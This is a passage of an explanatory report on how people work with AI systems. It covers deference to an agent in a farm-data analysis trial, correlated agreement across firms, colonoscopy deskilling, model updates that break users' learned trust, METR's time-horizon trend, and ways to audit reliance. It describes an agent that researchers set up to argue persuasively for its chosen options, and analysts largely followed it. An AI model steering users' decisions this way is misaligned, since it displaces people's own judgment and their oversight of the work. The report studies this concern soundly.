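The analysts also did better work with the agent than another 11 people did without AI. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with the agent. The comparison wasn't randomised, because the 11 had chosen to work without AI, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). They may therefore have differed from the rest in other ways, and 55% of 11 is only six people. Still, the gap is large enough that telling analysts to ignore the agent would be bad advice.

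The options were equally defensible, but each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, as 新智元 explains, and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. Some of the choices also depended on what the board wanted. Yield per hectare is the better measure if land is scarce, and yield per unit of cost is better if money is. The board had not said which it meant by "productivity", and neither the analyst nor the agent could work that out from the data. The right response was to ask the board or report the result both ways, because simply accepting the agent's option would treat the board's decision as a technical detail.

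Deferring also does more damage when many people defer to the same model. Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent without any assigned preference, and KIberblick reports that it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Suppose two firms analyse the farm data separately, and nothing favours either option on any of the four choices. If each analyst tosses a coin for each choice, they will agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both use an agent with the same preferences and each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree on all four about 33% of the time. A board that paid for a second opinion would take this as confirmation, even though much of the agreement came from the shared agent. This is correlation neglect again, and it is harder to correct because hardly anyone mentions the agent when explaining their choices.

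The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent would argue for one side, because the researchers had instructed this one to do so. The trial covered a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. A specialist in farm economics might have had firmer views about how to measure productivity.

However, the analysts had an hour to watch a single agent. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. People with that much to read will approve a lot of it unread, whatever the official division of work.

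The bail judges and hiring managers in earlier studies erred in the opposite direction by overruling algorithms too readily. One possible reason for this difference is that a risk score comes without an argument, while an agent gives a fluent one and then writes the accompanying code.

### Skills that fade

A division of work also depends on what each party can do, and people may lose skills they stop using. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

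In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the figures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
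| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it had stayed at 28.4%, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences.

But nobody assigned these examinations at random. Patients examined without the software after it arrived may have been healthier than those examined before, or the rate may have been falling anyway. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less carefully when there was none, and the figures can't distinguish this habit from lost skill. The habit would harm patients just as much, but a reminder or a few unassisted sessions might correct it, whereas lost skill would take longer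 to rebuild.

Later papers mostly treat the result as a warning. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises interpreting it cautiously but accepts that the software may change how doctors behave. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, concludes that skill loss may occur and notes that the field has not agreed on how doctors and the software should work together. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians who use AI and found only this study, so the confident claims about "deskilling" that often cite it have little evidence behind them.

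Software engineers have voiced a similar worry. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code, which would make them worse at supervising the agent. The study reported their impressions and did not test their skills, but the concern is reasonable because a supervisor needs much the same knowledge as the person who used to do the work.

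If skills do fade, a deferral rule can make them fade faster. In the earlier example of Chow's rule, the radiologist was right on 90% of the scans in question, and the machine passed her a scan whenever its confidence was below 85%. If her accuracy slips to 84%, the same calculation lowers the cut-off to 79%. The machine then handles more scans itself, she gets less practice, and her accuracy may slip again. Each step is correct under the rule, but the calculation covers only the current case and leaves out the value of having someone who can take over when the machine fails.

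### When the machine changes

People have to learn where a machine goes wrong to use it well, and an update can make what they have learned obsolete. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it on the group where it makes errors.

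Bansal and colleagues tested this with a game for online workers. A machine called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not and was right 80% of the time. Players could accept Marvin's label, in which case they gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed, which earned nothing. Accepting every label would have earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to discover which objects Marvin got wrong, such as all the blue squares.

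After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players the update only removed mistakes, so that Marvin now erred only on small blue squares, for example. For others it introduced new kinds of mistakes. Those players did worse than players who received no update, even though their version of Marvin was more accurate. Players whose update added no new mistakes did better.

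A better machine can do so much harm because of the payoffs. The table shows the calculation for an extreme case, in which every mistake after the harmful update is of a new kind.

| Situation | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|
| Old machine, and the player knows its mistakes | 3.2 cents |
| New machine with no new mistakes, and the player goes by the old ones | 3.2 cents |
| New machine with only new mistakes, and the player goes by the old ones | 0.2 cents |
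| New machine, and the player has learned its mistakes | 3.4 cents |

The player can gain at most 0.2 cents per object from this update, but it costs her 3 cents until she relearns the machine's mistakes. In the game, she could relearn them within a few dozen rounds because she saw the result of each decision immediately. A radiologist may wait years to learn of a missed cancer, and people revise their view of an assistant slowly even with immediate feedback.

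Bansal and colleagues also propose a *compatibility score*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The score is 81% in the extreme case above. They trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, and the scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The first model in each pair was trained on only 200 examples and the second on 5,000, so an ordinary update would probably change less. But ordinary training takes no account of which cases the previous version got right, so it does not discourage new mistakes on them.

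Developers can discourage them by adding a term to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ordinary loss on the cases the old version got right

A larger λ gives more weight to avoiding new mistakes. Raising it reduces accuracy only slightly at first, and the loss becomes large only when the developer wants nearly perfect compatibility. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the idea by fitting each update to the individual user, though the benefit varied widely between groups of users. An organisation that buys its software can't retrain it, but it can run both versions on its old cases before switching and tell staff which kinds of case the new one gets wrong.

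Language models change faster than this research assumed. The evaluation organisation METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon on its largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. METR (2026) had estimated in January that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, so the rate depends on the tasks and the period.

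A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. Suppose a firm looked at what agents could manage last December and decided to give them programming jobs of up to one hour, leaving longer ones to people. The equivalent limit now would be about ten hours. Even specialists misjudge the pace. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher found that software forecasts they had made for 2026 in mid-January were much too conservative a month later.

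An agent with a ten-hour horizon would fail half of its ten-hour jobs, so the horizon alone doesn't make those jobs safe to hand over. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the trend looks very similar at 80% reliability, but that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. The figures show how quickly a limit goes out of date, but a firm still has to test agents on its own work to find the new one. Anthropic's engineers described the boundary of what they delegated as a "moving target". Reviewing such a boundary with each new model would work better than reviewing it once a year.

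### What an organisation can measure

The most useful record is the answer a person gives before she sees the machine's. If a hospital keeps both answers and later learns the correct one, it can count the rescued and spoiled cases and see whether its radiologist still adds anything. Where no answer is correct, as in the farm study, the record at least shows how often people move towards the machine. Recording first answers in a random tenth of cases would limit the extra work. Writing down an answer makes people think harder, which is welcome, but it means the sampled cases may go better than the rest. According to KIberblick, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or make the best case for every option.

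In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) concludes from the trial that asking people afterwards is a poor way to learn how much they relied on the machine. Turner proposes instructing the agent to state each choice it makes and why a competent analyst might choose differently.

Software can also count decisions from transcripts. Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in coding sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The method is cheap enough to run every week, but it probably overstates people's share, because an analyst who types "use yield per hectare" after reading the agent's argument for it would presumably be credited with the decision.

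Audits of overrides need a lot of data. If people are right in 55% of their overrides, an auditor needs about 800 overrides with known outcomes to have a good chance of distinguishing that from the break-even rate of 50%. Few departments have that many, so most will have to pool their records or look for kinds of override that go wrong very often. The audit should also include a random sample of the recommendations people accepted, because auditors can't tell from a falling override rate whether people have stopped checking.

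Periodic work without the machine measures people's skill and helps to preserve it. Norway's national endoscopy register already records how often doctors find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* uses this measure to study how the software affects doctors over time. But a clinic can't expect to spot a single doctor's decline this way. It takes about 800 unassisted examinations before and 800 after to reliably detect a fall like the Polish one, and the Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 before and 34 after.

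Patients examined without the software may also miss out on its help. Radiologists can avoid this by reading old scans with known outcomes. A set of such scans can include far more cancers than a normal day's work, so each session provides more information about the radiologist. However, radiologists who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.
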